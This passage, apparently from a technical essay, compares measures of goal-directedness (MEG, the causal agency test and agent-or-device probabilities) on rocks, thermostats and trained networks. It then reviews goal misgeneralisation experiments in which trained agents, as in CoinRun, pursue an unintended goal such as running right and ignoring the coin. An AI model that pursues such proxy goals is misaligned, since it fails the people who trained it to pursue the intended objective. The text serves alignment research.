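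MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system's MEG for the earlier variable is at least as high as for the later one. The proof assigns each value of the earlier variable the average utility of what follows it, so a utility function over the earlier variable can produce every prediction that one over the later variable can. Researchers therefore needn't look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of a goal. If a system is steering towards a result next week, and tomorrow's state captures everything it does to bring that result about, the evidence will already be visible tomorrow.

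The drawback is that MEG can't distinguish such a means from an end. If the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, MEG gives the same score for cheese as for relief from hunger, whereas the causal test can separate the two.

### Calculating the score over many steps

With several decisions in a row, a soft-optimal policy has to take later choices into account. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the algorithm assigns a value to each action in each state:

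Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_t+1(d′ | s′)) ]

The first term is the utility at the current step. The second is a softened version of the best value available from the next state, *s*′. At the last step, only the first term remains. The soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q).

To find the best β, the algorithm compares the average utility of the real system with that of the soft-optimal policy. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if it does worse. Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search finds the best β, or approaches it when the best β is infinite.

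When the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck at a local maximum and miss a better utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Walking near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign utilities to squares.

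One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and a simpler case shows what to expect. Suppose a mouse can leave a room by any of four doors, some with cheese behind them, and always uses the same door, which has cheese. If only that door has cheese, the mouse's MEG for cheese is log 4, or 1.39. If two doors have cheese, a policy that picks between them at random is just as successful, and the score falls to 0.69. If all four have cheese, the score is zero. The mouse's score for the best utility function over doors stays at 1.39 in every case, because it always uses the same door.

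In CliffWorld, the goal region ran for one to four squares along the top row and the back column. The agent followed an optimal policy each time. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs of the algorithm.

| Goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score falls as the task becomes easier, but rises from 16.8 to 18.9 for the largest goal. Enlarging the goal can also change which route is best, so the score doesn't have to fall each time the goal grows. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal. A utility function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts the agent's behaviour better than the actual reward does.

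For the smallest goal, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This could hardly happen if the algorithm had searched perfectly, because the actual reward is a function of the agent's square and the network could have learned something very close to it. The algorithm failed to find a utility function that good, so a low unknown-utility score is weaker evidence than a high one.

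The other experiment made the agent increasingly random, by having it depart from its best action with some error rate ε.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but the known-utility score falls surprisingly fast. With a one-square goal, it drops from 37.8 with no errors to 2.4 at an error rate of only 0.1. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent mostly makes mistakes that lose little utility and rarely steps off a cliff, whereas this agent errs just as often where errors lose a lot. It therefore earns no more utility than a soft-optimal agent that is far more random. The unknown-utility score falls less because the network can find a utility function under which errors lose about the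 same amount everywhere. So an agent that pursues a clear goal but makes random errors in its movements can score very low for that goal.

The small rise at the end of the known-utility column may come from MEG's missing sign. If ε is the probability of taking an action other than the best one, and there are four moves, the agent is random at ε = 0.75. At 0.9 it does worse than random, which also raises MEG.

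### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard offer the most sustained criticism of MEG. They argue that it gives strange results in odd cases, can't tell similar goals apart and breaks down when agents interact. Some of these objections fail when checked against the definition, but others identify real limits.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's first case, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Every strategy is then equally good, so they conclude that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything beyond its influence. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG gives every behaviour in this grid a score of zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. However, a score of zero here means only that the behaviour provides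 no evidence of the goal. The problem is that MEG can miss a goal the mouse may well have, since a hungry mouse that searches the empty grid systematically also scores zero for cheese. Testing the mouse in grids that sometimes contain cheese would solve this.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the property about utilities the system can't affect covers this case, since the mouse's moves may lead to different states with the same utility. But the definition alone gives a score of zero, because the most random policy is uniform when the utility is the same whatever the mouse does.

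A stone that can't move is a bigger problem for MEG than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. They accept that MEG may already handle it, and it does if the model gives the stone only one option, because the maximum score is then log 1, or zero. But suppose a modeller gives the stone the same three options as a mouse: left, right and stay. The stone always stays. Staying and moving away from the cheese both miss it, so they tie as the worst options. The best prediction gives staying a probability of ½, compared with ⅓ for random guessing, so the stone's MEG for cheese is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. This is more than the 80 per cent mouse gets. A signed score would be −0.41, which would class the stone as avoiding cheese. Both scores depend on treating moves the stone could never make as options it turned down.

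### How specific is the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about which cheese the mouse wants applies to any goal that has a more detailed version. For example, a tennis player may want simply to win, or to win by a certain margin.

Like the causal test, MEG can distinguish such goals only if the model includes the relevant detail and the tests vary it. If cheddar is the only cheese, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" make the same predictions and get the same score. If the mouse instead chooses between cheddar and brie, and their sides vary, a mouse that wants cheddar scores 0.69 for the type of cheese, while one that wants any cheese and picks at random scores zero.

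The objection is more serious when the goal is unknown. Adding detail to the target can raise the score but never lower it, because every utility function over the simpler target is still available. In CliffWorld, for example, with the largest goal region, a utility function for a narrower set of squares scored 35.4, while the reward the agent had actually optimised scored 18.9. MEG favours narrow goals because a system is less likely to reach them by accident. Anyone who took the highest-scoring utility function to be the agent's goal would have concluded that the agent cared only about the nearest squares. The agent had no reason to go to the others, so its behaviour couldn't show that it would have accepted them.

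### More than one mouse

In another example from Rajcic and Søgaard, two mice in a grid decide at the same moment, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. The resulting graph contains a loop, which the causal models behind MEG don't allow. Breaking the loop with game theory requires finding an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each mouse does its best given what the other does. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

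But the loop comes from assuming that each mouse can see the choice the other is making at that moment. If they move at the same time, neither can see the other's choice, and if one moves first, only the second can, so there is no loop in either case. MEG also doesn't require an equilibrium. To score one mouse, a researcher can treat the other's actual policy as part of the environment.

Suppose a rival heads for the cheese half the time, and each mouse wins half the races when both do. The first mouse then gets the cheese 75 per cent of the time when it goes for it, and never when it doesn't. If it goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is still 0.19, because going for the cheese is still the better option even though the rival has made it worth less. If the two mice cooperate, we could instead treat both moves as decisions and score the pair for the utility they share.

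MEG is harder to calculate if the rival learns, because it compares the mouse with policies the mouse might have followed, and a rival that adapts would have behaved differently against each of them. The choice of model also matters more. A mouse that bluffs by moving away from the cheese may appear to be failing unless the model runs long enough to include the rival's response. But the presence of a second agent doesn't by itself make goal-directedness impossible to measure.

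### How much depends on the modeller

Abel and colleagues claim that goals depend on a chosen frame. In support, they cite the classic result that, when inferring goals from behaviour, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. MEG handles that particular case well, because a constant utility function always scores zero. As with the causal test, others can check the result once a researcher has fixed the modelling choices, which for MEG are the decisions, options, target and test distribution. Even Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that any measure of goal-directedness is objective, accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions and stick to suitable settings.

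MEG nevertheless depends heavily on the choice of variables, which MacDermott and colleagues list among its main limits. If the chosen variables leave out the one that a system's behaviour is directed towards, the system's score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system isn't goal-directed.

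Assumptions in the model about what information the system has can matter just as much. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese and follows a smell that indicates the right direction 80 per cent of the time. A model that includes only the cheese's position gives this mouse a score of 0.19, as if it were pursuing the cheese only weakly. If the model also includes the smell and treats the mouse as responding to it, the score is 0.69, because the mouse always makes the best choice given what it knows.

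*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this confusion of effort with ability by comparing a system's performance with what it could have achieved if it had made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as it could, 0 means that it did no better than random, and a negative score means that it did worse than random. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged its capabilities. A mouse with a poor sense of smell could therefore score 1. Unlike MEG, this method requires someone to identify and measure the relevant abilities first.

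The other main limitation is that MEG depends on the test distribution. It averages over the situations that a system's own policy leads it into, so a small difference between two policies can produce a large difference in their scores. For example, a robot might turn east when it enters a building and search the east wing purposefully, but wander aimlessly whenever it is in the west wing. A copy that differs only in turning west at the entrance would spend all its time in the west wing and could score far lower. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG after interventions might separate true goals from ones that fit only by coincidence, a proposal that later comparisons take up.

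For the means-variability condition, this limit matters more than the amount of computation required. The mouse's score reflects how its moves vary with circumstances, since it uses different moves to reach the cheese from each side. But nobody changes the effects of those moves, so a mouse that would keep making the same movements after someone reversed their effects gets the same 0.69 as one that would adapt.

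The algorithms don't need an explicit causal graph, and recorded runs are enough to represent the system's own behaviour, but the researcher must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may be infeasible in large environments.

They think that looking inside a system might eventually reveal which variables it cares about, and plan to apply MEG to utility functions over a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found there. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. Another classifier, given the networks' raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside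 the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

Their experiment is weak evidence against examining a network's internals, because it tested only raw weights. A network's activations may be easier to interpret, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites several studies that found language models choosing a later output before generating the words leading up to it. The example of the mouse and the yellow object is a better objection, because even a perfect reading of the mouse's internal states would show only that it was searching for something yellow. We would have to look at its surroundings to connect that search with cheese.

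## Simple devices and frozen networks: where the verdicts differ

Anyone can work out in advance what a rock or a thermostat would do in any situation. So if the causal test, the comparison of agents with devices and MEG disagree about one of these objects, the disagreement must come from the measures, not from some hidden fact about the object.

### A rock that fits a pipe

Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that blocks a pipe. To apply the three measures to it, suppose that rocks come in ten sizes. Only rocks of this size stop the flow, because smaller ones wash through the pipe and larger ones never get into it.

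The model for the causal test has two variables, the size of the rock and the flow of water. If an experimenter widens the pipe, the water runs again but the rock stays the same size. No arrow runs into the rule that governs the rock's size, so the procedure finds no decision and no utility. Kenton and colleagues get the same result for a chain of three variables in which each causes the next.

MEG gives the opposite result. If we treat the rock's size as a decision with ten options and stopping the flow as the goal, its actual size is the only best option. The rock therefore gets the maximum score for ten options under the formula from MacDermott and colleagues, which is log 10, or about 2.30. A mouse that always gets its cheese scores only 0.69, because it has two options. Dividing each score by its maximum would only make the two scores equal.

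The score makes more sense as evidence about the rock's history. A score of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of ten, so a rock of this size is ten times as likely if someone chose it to stop the water as if its size is a matter of chance. If we first thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a plumber put the rock there, finding that it fits should raise this to about one in a hundred. But that is evidence of a plumber with a goal, and the rock would behave the same way if no plumber had put it there. We also have to count the rock's size as a single decision. Someone who counted a new decision every day would reach a score of 230 after a hundred days, although nothing had changed.

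The comparison of agents with devices depends on which goals we consider. With a single observation and ten possible sizes, the device formula gives the rock's size a probability of 1/10. If stopping the flow is the only possible goal, the agent formula gives it 1/2, and the probability of "agent" is 0.83. If we allow ten goals, one for each size, the agent formula also gives 1/10, and the probability of "agent" is 0.5. The higher figure comes from considering only the goal that the rock happens to serve.

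Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone, which is easier to dismiss as goal-directed than the rock in the pipe. A goal of reaching the ground doesn't by itself explain why the stone's path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. The rock in the pipe has no path to explain, so a goal can fit everything we observe about it.

Both measures agree with the causal test when the rock is tried in more pipes, because the observations then include the variation that the causal test requires. If we try the rock in ten pipes, each needing a different size of rock to block it, it stops the flow in only one. A size picked at random would do equally well on average, so the rock's MEG for stopping the flow falls to zero. The probability of "agent" falls to about two in a million if the device explanation treats the rock as having no input and stopping the flow is the only goal.

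### A thermostat with its wires swapped

A thermostat with two settings, warm and cool, is in a room that is cold half the time and hot the other half. It selects "warm" when the room is cold and "cool" when the room is hot. If utility is 1 when the room becomes comfortable and −1 when it gets worse, this is the only optimal policy, so MEG is log 2, or about 0.69.

This score reflects a real difference in behaviour between circumstances, but only because the room's temperature varies. A heater jammed on "warm" scores zero for comfort in the same room. If the room is cold 90 per cent of the time, the jammed heater scores 0.37. If the room is always cold, it scores 0.69, and MEG can't distinguish it from a working thermostat.

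Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that "warm" cools the room and "cool" heats it. The thermostat still selects "warm" when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues describe the same kind of change, a heater that starts to cool, and conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent because it will not adapt.

Unsigned MEG stays at 0.69, because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, but signed MEG falls to −0.69. The negative sign shows that the thermostat no longer makes the room comfortable, although a device built to make rooms uncomfortable would get the same score. To tell that the thermostat has failed to adapt, we have to compare its signed scores before and after the swap, since a controller that adapted would return to 0.69.

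We could also compute a single score over rooms with both kinds of wiring. If half the rooms have swapped wires, the thermostat does no better than chance and its MEG for comfort is zero. But if we leave the utility function open and include the wiring in the target, the score returns to 0.69, because the search can find a function that favours comfort when the wires are normal and discomfort when they are swapped. Like the twitching creature's utility function, this one merely describes what the system does.

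The agent-or-device comparison can also fail to distinguish a working thermostat from one with swapped wires. Suppose we record 20 of the working thermostat's choices, ten in a cold room and ten in a hot one. If comfort is the only goal we consider, the agent explanation gives these choices a probability of 1/21. The device explanation gives 1/11 for each type of room, or 1/121 altogether, so the probability of "agent" is 0.85. Swapping the wires leaves this probability unchanged because the agent formula averages over all error rates, including 100 per cent, and with only two options, an agent that always errs is as predictable as one that never does.

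The result changes if the wires are normal for half the record and swapped for the other half. The device's rule still fits all 20 choices, but the goal of comfort fits only ten, so the probability of "agent" drops to about three in 100,000. For a controller that reversed its settings when the wires were swapped, the probability would be above 0.9999, even if it made one mistake. The formula can therefore detect sensitivity to the effects of actions, provided that those effects change during the record.

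The figure of 0.85 also depends on how we describe devices. It falls to 0.67 if we allow only the four fixed rules that are possible with two settings and two types of room, with occasional errors. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" for a simpler reason, which is that it can be described about as briefly with a rule (start heating when the temperature is too low) as with a goal (keep the temperature close to the chosen one).

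Dennett was willing to treat the thermostat as an intentional system, though he considered it the most degenerate case worth discussing. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different connections the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about this boiler only because someone has attached it to this boiler. The thermostat contains no information about which connection is the right one, which helps explain why swapping the wires doesn't change its policy.

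Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a *unity condition* that would exclude thermostats: we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A link between one stimulus and one movement explains all of this, so we have no reason to mention food. We would have a reason if the animal responded to many different signs with many different movements, and the situations shared only the fact that it could do something to get food. A thermostat is more like the animal in the first case.

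Bennett's condition is a stricter version of variation with circumstances, since it requires a wide variety of means, not just two settings. But it doesn't require sensitivity to what actions bring about. An animal with a long enough list of fixed responses could get food by running, climbing and swimming without responding to changes in what those movements achieve.

Bennett thinks a vending machine has even less claim to a goal than a thermostat. He rejects as absurd Ned Block's earlier suggestion that its goal is to take in coins, because nothing the machine does gets coins into it. Its MEG for taking in coins is also zero, provided that its actions don't affect whether people insert them. The machine isn't an agent under the causal test either, because changing how people use coins doesn't change its rule.

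*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat that fails with its wiring unchanged because its thermometer is stuck at 67°F. The heater keeps running, but the reading never rises and the thermostat doesn't change its behavior. The reading no longer depends on the room's temperature, so no rule based on the current reading alone could do better. But a controller that kept a record could detect the fault because hours of heating had not changed the reading.

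### When the maker adapts

Kenton and colleagues qualify their verdict on the thermostat. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

They say the same about *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts the numbers that determine a network's outputs (its weights) so that the network's actions bring more reward. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally isn't one, because its weights no longer change.

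The timing of an intervention can change the verdict, as in the following example. A network steers a simulated mouse along a row of squares. It receives the direction of the cheese as input and sends signal A or signal B. During training, A moves the mouse left and B moves it right, so the network learns to send A when the cheese is on the left. If someone then freezes the weights and swaps the effects of the two signals, the network drives the mouse away from the cheese until it reaches a wall, and keeps it there. If the effects are swapped before training instead, the network learns to send B when the cheese is on the left, and the mouse gets the cheese.

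The experimenter makes the same change to the movement rule in both cases. The causal graph has an arrow from this rule to the policy if training comes after the change, but not if training is already over. If the utility is closeness to the cheese, the frozen network has the same MEG per move as the thermostat. This is 0.69 before the reversal. After the reversal, it is 0.69 if we ignore the sign and −0.69 if we include it.

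The timing matters in practice when people can override a system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a case from Langlois and Everitt in which a human may replace the action an agent has chosen. The best policy generally depends on how these replacements work, so the causal test gives an arrow from the override rule to the policy. But if people start overriding a network only after its weights are frozen, a policy that depends only on its current input can't adjust to the new rule. Whether a network adjusts for overrides may therefore depend on whether its training included them.

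The two measures disagree most about large networks such as AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues would describe it by its goal of winning, but the causal test would normally exclude it once training is over. If match organisers changed the scoring so that the player with less territory won, a person could learn of this and adapt. The network receives only board positions, so it would keep choosing moves that won under the old scoring.

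One could argue that the maker's adaptation should count as the device's own. Kenton and colleagues think that the system should often include the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. Bennett gives an argument that supports a similar conclusion. Suppose an animal has obtained food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, and can now get food only by digging. Its past successes are evidence that it will dig, but only if it is no coincidence that so many of its mechanisms bring it food. The explanation could be that the animal learns what works, or that evolution preserved those mechanisms because they brought food to its ancestors. Evolution could in principle support the prediction even if each animal's responses were completely rigid, though Bennett bets that no such animals exist.

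A designer can play the same role for a thermostat. If we know someone designed it to keep rooms comfortable, we can reasonably predict that it will do so even in a draught nobody has tested it on. But this reasoning works only under conditions like those the designer planned for. After the electrician swaps the wires, anyone who predicts the thermostat's effect from the designer's aim will be wrong every time.

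The case of two identical rocks gives a stronger reason to distinguish the maker from the device. A plumber chose one rock to block a pipe, and the other rolled into an identical pipe by itself. If the plumber's choice counted as the rock varying its own means, the first rock would have a goal and the second would not, although no later experiment on the rocks alone could distinguish them. The means-variability condition concerns what a system would do in different circumstances, so either both rocks meet it or neither does. Bennett takes a similar view of animals, holding against Dennett that we can have reason to attribute thoughts and wants to an animal without assuming anything about how it came to exist, because the attribution depends on how the animal relates to actual and possible environments.

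More accurately, the plumber varies the means, and the rock is one of them. The maker's end may also differ from the one the device appears to serve. A manufacturer paid for every hour of heating might build thermostats that let rooms get slightly too warm, and would change the design if customers began paying for comfort instead. The causal test would then identify income as the end of the manufacturer and thermostat together, even though the thermostat itself responds only to temperature.

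A causal graph that leaves out a device's maker can hide this distinction. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler and might change his watering habits if the grass needed less water. If he puts the sprinkler on a timer, it will keep the same schedule until he resets it. A graph that includes the sprinkler's policy but not Mr Jones would still have an arrow from the type of grass to the policy, as if the sprinkler itself had adapted. If an experimenter changed the grass and kept Mr Jones from resetting the timer, the schedule would stay the same.

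The length of the test can have the same effect. If engineers retrain a network every night and someone reverses its controls at noon, the network fails all afternoon but may succeed the next morning. A two-day test, unlike a one-hour test, therefore examines the engineers as well as the network. Before calling the network or the combined system an agent, an experimenter has to state who can change the policy during the test and how much time they have.

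### Fixed weights with a memory

A network with fixed weights can still adapt if it has a memory. A *recurrent network* updates a set of internal values with each input, so the same weights can produce different responses to the same input. A language model with fixed weights can similarly adapt to text it has just read.

A machine with two levers shows how much such a memory can achieve. One lever pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Before each episode, a coin toss decides which lever is the good one. A policy without memory wins only half the time on average, however it chooses. A policy that remembers just its last pull can do better by following a fixed rule of repeating the last choice if it paid out and switching if it didn't.

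The first pull is on the good lever half the time. A first pull on the good lever wins with probability 0.9, in which case the rule repeats the choice. A first pull on the bad lever loses with probability 0.9, in which case the rule switches. Either way, the next pull is on the good lever 90 per cent of the time, as is every later pull. From the second pull onwards, the policy wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time.

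Reinforcement learning over many episodes of this type would favour such a rule over any policy without memory, because the rule brings more reward. A recurrent network could store the last choice and its result in its activations and use them after training ends. A better policy would combine the results of many pulls, but this simple rule shows that a network can adapt with fixed weights.

If someone switches the two levers mid-episode, the policy picks the good lever only 10 per cent of the time on the next pull, because it relies on a result from before the switch. On the pull after that, it picks the good lever 90 per cent of the time again. The switch is equivalent to swapping the thermostat's wires, and the policy recovers after one pull without any change to its weights.

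Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent, which leaves room for this exception. Their bandit example works the same way. An arrow from the rule for rewards to the policy represents learning in the first round. This arrow is terminal because, if both levers pay equally often, the second pull is equally likely to be on either one, however high the rate, so the policy no longer responds to the rule for rewards. But if we treat a whole episode as one trial and the position of the good lever as an ordinary variable, the network follows a single unchanging policy and the test finds no agent.

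The agent-or-device comparison treats this policy much like the thermostat. The policy's input is whether the previous pull won or lost, and its output is whether to stay or switch. If we consider only the goal of winning, the probability of "agent" is again 0.85 after 20 observations of the second pull, ten following a win and ten following a loss. The rule is also about as short as the goal, so a comparison of their lengths could again go either way.

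MEG is more informative here than it was for the thermostat. In an episode of two pulls, the levers are equally good on the first pull, so that pull adds nothing to the score. After a win, repeating the choice wins 82 per cent of the time and switching wins 18 per cent of the time, and after a loss the figures are reversed. The policy always makes the better choice on the second pull, which gives it a MEG of 0.69. A network that always pulled the left lever would score zero.

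The score of 0.69 reflects sensitivity to what actions bring about, because the effects of pulling each lever vary between episodes. A test on thermostats could vary the effects of actions in the same way if a coin toss decided how each thermostat was wired. An ordinary thermostat would then score zero for comfort, while one that remembered whether its last choice had helped could score 0.69 on its second choice. MEG can track this reading of the means-variability condition if the test distribution varies the effects of actions and the system can find out about them.

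Training still limits which changes a network can adapt to. Suppose one lever on a machine always pays and the other never does, but the two swap after every win. A person would soon learn to alternate between them and win every time. The policy that repeats wins would pull the winning lever again, get nothing, switch, win, and repeat the cycle. It would win half the time, no more often than a random policy. The weights do not change in this case either, but the memory now leads the policy to the wrong lever after every win.

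### The verdicts compared

In the table below, the network without memory steers the mouse, and the network with memory repeats wins. The agent probabilities allow for one possible goal unless stated otherwise. They use 20 choices divided equally between two situations, except for the rock, which has only one size. MEG is for one decision, which is the second pull for the network with memory. For the thermostats, the readings concern comfort. In the two rows that include a maker, the scores are for the finished device.

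| System | Variation with circumstances | Recovery from disturbance | Sensitivity to what actions bring about | Causal test | Probability of "agent" | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | No | No | No | Not an agent | 0.83, or 0.50 with ten goals | 2.30 |
| Thermostat, normal wires | Yes | Yes | No | Not an agent | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Thermostat, swapped wires | No | No | No | Not an agent | 0.85 | 0.69 (signed: −0.69) |
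| Thermostat with its designer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the designer learns of the change in time | Agent | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Frozen network without memory | Yes | Yes | No | Not an agent | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Network with its training process | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training follows the change | Agent | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Frozen network with memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, for changes like those in training | Agent, if the rule for rewards counts as a mechanism | 0.85 | 0.69 |

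## Goals that fit equally well until the environment changes

We know what a thermostat is for, but with a trained network we know only what its trainers rewarded. The network may have learned to pursue something else that always came with the reward during training. An experiment with a simple video game made this problem well known.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible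 place.

The agent still handled obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin is a poor way to detect the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in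 plain view behind it.

### Why more training levels wouldn't help

Let *R* be a utility function that gives 1 for getting the coin, and let *R*′ give 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, a run gets the coin if and only if it reaches the right-hand end, so every policy has the same average utility under both functions. MEG depends on a utility function only through these averages, so the agent has the same MEG for *R* and *R*′, however many training levels we include.

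The comparison of agents with devices has the same problem. Both goals give the agent's moves the same probability, so observing the moves doesn't change the odds between the goals. We could give "go right" a higher starting weight because it is simpler, but then we would be choosing between the goals based on our own preference rather than the agent's behaviour.

A simplified game shows how moving the coin helps. A runner starts in the middle of a corridor and chooses left or right. One runner always goes right, and another always goes to the coin. The table gives each runner's MEG for each goal.

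| Runner | Coin always on the right: coin / right-hand end | Coin on the left half the time: coin / right-hand end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes right | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0 / 0.69 |
| Always goes to the coin | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0 |

The two runners behave identically in the first column, so no behavioural measure could tell them apart there. In the second column, each runner keeps its full score for only one of the two goals.

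Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from moving aimlessly. They scripted several kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid and applied Orseau and colleagues' formulas, with every accessible square as a possible goal. A path that led efficiently to the target's old position got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to its new position. A path that was random except where it happened to join a familiar route got only 0.07. They formally define goal misgeneralisation as a case where the agent explanation is more probable than the device explanation in the new environment, but the reward is low. They acknowledge that suitable starting weights for the goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

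### What each change rules out

The result of moving the coin counts against the goal "get the coin", but it doesn't establish "go right", because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

Across 950 images, the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell. Kenton and colleagues, in their analysis of actor-critic systems, described the actor's goal as getting a high estimate from the critic. That describes the actor during training, but after training this actor ran past the point its critic rated most highly.

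In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line was in the way. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network's design and the way it learned.

In a third game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent behaved as if collecting keys were a goal in itself. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

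None of these experiments changes the effects of the agent's moves. The CoinRun agent's behavior does vary with circumstances, since it jumps over different obstacles in different levels to reach the same end. But it has no memory and sees only one frame at a time, so it would fail the third reading whichever goal we attribute to it, as would the frozen network that steered the mouse.

### How common must the revealing levels be?

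Trainers can prevent the problem by including some levels where the goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of each level, and it could then handle coins placed anywhere.

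Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the unintended goal does badly on the intended one. They varied the share of these levels in three maze games. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation when the share was below about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third.

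Their first theorem explains how this can happen. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere matches the best policy on the other levels and falls short by at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce this policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible, since it doesn't model which of the acceptable policies a network tends to learn.

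A measure that averages over levels is similarly insensitive. If the coin in the corridor is on the left 2 per cent of the time, the runner that always goes right still has a MEG of 0.60 for the coin. A small share of levels that separate the two goals may be enough to change what a network learns, yet barely change the score of a network that has learned the wrong goal.

### Scoring a thermostat across different wirings

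MacDermott and colleagues left their proposal to compute MEG after interventions for future work. The following version is only an illustration of how it might work:

1. List the interventions, and give each intervention *i* a weight *wᵢ*, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Treat the intervention as something the system could observe before it acts.
3. Find the single value of β that best predicts the system's choices across the whole mixture.
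4. Subtract the score for random guessing.

In symbols:

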